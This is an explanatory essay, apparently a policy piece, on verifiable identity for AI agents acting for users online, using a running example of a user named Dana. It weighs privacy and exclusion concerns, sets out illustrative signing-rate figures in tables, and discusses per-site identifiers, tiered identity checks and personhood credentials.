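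This can happen even if no single item is unique. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) uses the term "partial identifiers" for details that several agents share, such as the software version or a code calculated from the model's weights. Suppose a million people use the same agent product as Dana. If one in 20 has her version, 50,000 people remain. If one in 100 of those has connected the same set of tools, 500 remain, and if one in 500 of those has the same language and spending settings, only Dana is left. This assumes the details are independent. An agent that sent all four details to every site would be as easy to follow as one that sent her name.

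If her agent's actions carried a verifiable identity, Dana would lose less privacy on sites where she has an account than on sites she now visits anonymously without one. Her bank and the shop that delivers her parcels already know who she is. A shared agent identifier would let the bank, the shop and a job site match their records, but they may already be able to do that with her email address.

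South and colleagues suggest giving an agent separate credentials for separate parts of a user's life, so that an assistant couldn't use information from work documents to fill in a personal form. Chan and colleagues would show sensitive details only to the parties that need them, but they admit that a party that has learned a user's identity can pass it on, deliberately or by accident. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that attackers could steal IDs or use them to single out particular agents and their users.

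Some people use an agent because a disability makes websites hard to navigate, as Flanagan mentions. The label "agent" reveals little about them as long as many other people use agents for convenience, but the name of a product designed for blind people reveals a great deal. A site that wants to recognize agents therefore shouldn't ask why someone uses one. Not asking doesn't help these users if the site then blocks their agents. A blind customer might be unable to use the site at all, while Dana would only lose some time.

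### Exclusion by sites and registries

Supporters of identification expect a reliable form of it to get more honest agents admitted to sites. Mozilla's *PACT* explains that many sites would like to allow agents that act for individual users and stop those that flood them with traffic, but they block both because they can't tell them apart.

Verifiable identity would also help sites that want to block honest agents. Google Cloud sells a fraud-prevention service that lets a site allow or block agents based on their identity and other factors. A shop could use it to block a program that tests stolen passwords, or every shopping agent except its own. Flanagan notes that agents challenge some business models when they compare prices and complete purchases without their users seeing an advertisement. Amazon's treatment of Comet and Muse shows that large sites will act on such concerns.

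Mozilla made a similar criticism of Web Environment Integrity, a Google proposal to have a user's device certify the browser it was running. Google abandoned the proposal in 2023. Mozilla argues that if sites had admitted only approved browsers, building a new one would have become virtually impossible. New agents could face the same barrier if sites admitted only approved agents.

This is probably the most serious objection on the consumer web, because no improvement to the identifier can resolve it. Europe dealt with it by requiring banks to admit apps that identified themselves. Where no such rule exists, developers have to rely on each site's owner to let their agents in.

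Small developers may face a further obstacle if agents have to appear in a registry, though they could get an identifier without one. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* favours decentralized identifiers, which software generates cryptographically and which are unique without any central provider. A student building an agent at home could create one in a second, but a spammer could create a million just as easily. Sites will therefore still look for a track record or a recommendation, and established companies have more of both.

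Mozilla sees the same danger in its own project. Sites that know little about the parties vouching for visitors may accept only a few familiar ones, which would become the new gatekeepers. Mozilla proposes calculating how much abuse comes through each party, without revealing who vouched for whom, so that a new party could earn trust through good results. The idea is sensible, but Mozilla says many details of the system remain unsettled.

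### Dishonest agents will not sign

Requiring agent identity may burden only honest agents, since a criminal has no reason to attach an honest signature to a fraudulent request. Supporters can reply that each honest agent that signs makes the remaining unsigned ones more suspicious. How much this helps depends on how many honest agents sign.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 agent sessions are malicious and never signed. If 30% of the 900 honest sessions are signed, 630 honest sessions remain unsigned, so malicious sessions make up 100 of the 730 unsigned ones, or about 14%. The table shows this share for other signing rates. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has published the true ones.

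| Honest sessions that are signed | Honest sessions left unsigned | Malicious share of unsigned sessions | Honest sessions lost per malicious one if the site blocks all unsigned agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 900 | 10% | 9 |
| 30% | 630 | 14% | 6.3 |
| 60% | 360 | 22% | 3.6 |
| 90% | 90 | 53% | 0.9 |
| 95% | 45 | 69% | 0.45 |

Signing 30% of honest sessions instead of none hardly changes the chance that an unsigned agent is malicious. An unsigned agent is more likely to be malicious than honest only once about 89% of honest sessions are signed. Until then, a site that blocked unsigned agents would turn away more honest agents than malicious ones. It could still reasonably require an extra check from unsigned agents or limit how fast they work, as Chan and colleagues suggest for payments.

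The example also assumes that the site knows which unsigned sessions come from agents. Suppose instead that it can't distinguish agents from people, and that honest people account for another 9,000 unsigned sessions. Malicious sessions then make up 1.03% of all unsigned sessions if 30% of honest agent sessions are signed, and 1.09% if 95% are. Signing therefore barely helps a site find malicious agents unless the site can also detect agents by their behaviour.

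Some malicious sessions will also be signed. If 20 of the 100 came from hijacked agents whose providers sign everything, then at a signing rate of 95%, about 2% of signed sessions would be malicious, and the share among unsigned ones would fall to 64%. A site that accepted every signed request would miss those 20.

It is unclear whether signing rates could ever reach 95%. Chan and colleagues point to HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's basic protocol, which gradually became normal without central enforcement because browsers, search engines and other organizations pushed for it. But sites didn't risk losing visitors by adopting HTTPS, whereas an agent that signs may be blocked. The more sites penalize agents for identifying themselves, the fewer agents will sign, and the less anyone can infer from an unsigned request.

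### Identifying agents only where it matters

Several proposals try to keep most of the benefit with fewer drawbacks. One is to use a different identifier for each site, which Dana's agent could calculate from a secret and the site's domain. Her bank would receive the same identifier every time and could keep a baseline for the agent, but the bank and a job site couldn't match their identifiers to each other. This removes most of the linking that a shared identifier would add, but sites could still link her activity through her email address.

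*Human Continuity for HTTP* (Brezun, 2026) applies the idea to people. Brezun works at Tools for Humanity, the company behind the iris-scanning identity project World. Under the draft, a site would receive one identifier for each verified human, covering all of that person's accounts, devices and agents. Someone banned for abuse couldn't return with a new account or agent. But a service that wanted to separate Dana's activity from her agent's would need a second identifier for the agent.

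Another proposal is to ask for more information as the stakes rise. Chan and colleagues would attach a user's identity only in high-stakes settings, such as when a company's AI system connects to critical infrastructure. For Dana's agent, the steps might look like this:

| Action | What the service could ask for |
|---|---|
| Reading a public page | Nothing |
| Reading Dana's past orders | Proof that she allowed an agent to read them |
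| Buying a €40 lamp | The same for purchases, plus the agent's product and version and her spending limit |
| Exporting 100,000 customer records | All of this, plus the particular copy of the agent and a number that leads to her approval |

This answers the objection about authority, since most requests would need no identity. It also limits how much anyone can learn about Dana from routine browsing. But small actions add up. An agent that bought 100 lamps could spend €4,000 without any single purchase seeming important, so the service would have to track the total and require more proof of identity as it grew.

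Chan and colleagues also suggest letting agents skip CAPTCHAs if they identify themselves. This would give honest developers a reason to sign even where nobody requires it.

A third option is to require agent identities inside companies and leave them voluntary on the open web. Dana's employer can refuse any agent without its own key, so it could reach nearly full coverage on its own systems. It already knows who its employees are, and it has no commercial reason to shut out agents it chose. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* also suggests that services expecting to deal only with agents could require IDs fairly easily, while those that also serve other visitors would find it harder.

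The case for agent identity is strongest inside a company, where most of the objections are weak. Employees might still reasonably object that a full record of their agents' actions also records their working day in detail. The rule would not help Dana's bank, which has to deal with whatever agent she picks.

### Proving that a human is present instead

Instead of asking agents to identify themselves, a site could ask people to prove that they are people. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a digital credential that does this without revealing anything else about its holder. A government could offer one to everyone with a tax number, for example. The scheme has two basic requirements:

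- An issuer gives each person at most one credential.
- The holder appears under a different pseudonym at each service, and nobody can link the pseudonyms, even if the services and the issuer work together.

The holder's device proves to a site that it has a valid credential without showing which one. Adler and colleagues rely on AI being unable to pass as a person in the physical world or break modern cryptography. The issuer could therefore require an appointment in person or check a physical document. *Personhood Credentials* (2025) describes versions that use iris scans, but Adler and colleagues say biometrics aren't necessary.

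The limit of one credential per person helps prevent mass abuse. If a forum allowed one account per credential, someone with 10,000 bots and three credentials could open only three accounts. A bank could also record the pseudonym for Dana's account, so a thief who logged in with her password and their own credential would appear under a different pseudonym.

But the credential doesn't show who is clicking. If Dana's agent can use the device that stores it, the agent can pass the check as easily as she can. South and colleagues treat this as an advantage, since a site meant for humans could admit agents that act for verified people. They would combine proof of personhood with a delegation from the user, so the agent would still need its own identity.

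Google (2026) announced on 2 September that websites could test Private Verification Tokens, which are meant to spare people CAPTCHAs, in Chrome 154. A site issues the tokens to a visitor during ordinary browsing, and the browser can redeem them later in private mode, where the site would otherwise not recognize the visitor. The tokens carry over trust that the visitor has already established. This is weaker than proof that the visitor is human, because nothing in Google's description requires a human to be present when the browser redeems the tokens. If Dana's ordinary sessions include her agent's work, the agent may have helped establish that trust.

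PACT applies a similar idea across different sites:

1. A company that already knows Dana, such as a VPN provider she pays, gives her browser an endorsement.
2. At a new site, her browser exchanges the endorsement for a credential. The site learns that someone on its list of trusted companies vouched for her, but not which one.
3. On each visit, the browser proves that the credential is in good standing. The site can increase or reduce the access it gives, but can't use it to link her visits.

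Mozilla argues that bots do harm mainly by operating on a scale no human could, so a site needs to limit each visitor's activity more than it needs to know who the visitor is. A paid subscription costs a spammer as much as it costs Dana, so getting around the limit with thousands of fake visitors is expensive.

*The open web doesn't need another trust oligopoly* (2026) objects that many legitimate visitors have nobody to vouch for them, including users of Tor (a network that hides its users' addresses), people with less common browsers, security researchers and programs that archive the web. It also expects endorsements to be bought and sold, which would push sites back towards checking people's hardware. Mozilla replies that visitors without an endorsement could still solve a CAPTCHA or create an account, so they would be no worse off than today. But Mozilla also says that bots now solve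 CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than people do. Sites may therefore not want to keep offering CAPTCHAs as an alternative for long.

Checks meant to confirm that a person is present when a request is made have the same weakness. Google Cloud's service can respond to suspicious agents by asking for a human to scan a QR code. Google is also testing a version of reCAPTCHA that uses a webcam to film the visitor making a gesture, such as a wave. *Google wants you to prove you're human with a controversial new reCAPTCHA* (McNeal, 2026) reports that people who can't perform the gesture get the older visual and audio puzzles instead.

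Disabled users need that alternative, but an agent could presumably ask for it too. Tom's Hardware's *Google's camera-based reCAPTCHA asks for a hand scan to prove you're human* reports that in 2024 researchers solved one older version of reCAPTCHA every time with ordinary image-recognition models. Google could make the alternative harder to get, but that would hurt the people who need it. McNeal adds that an earlier change to reCAPTCHA already causes problems for people whose Android phones run without Google's software.

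Like a tap on Dana's phone, even a perfect test of presence would show only that a human had been there. If the customer list disappeared, her employer would still need the agent's identity and a record of what she had approved.
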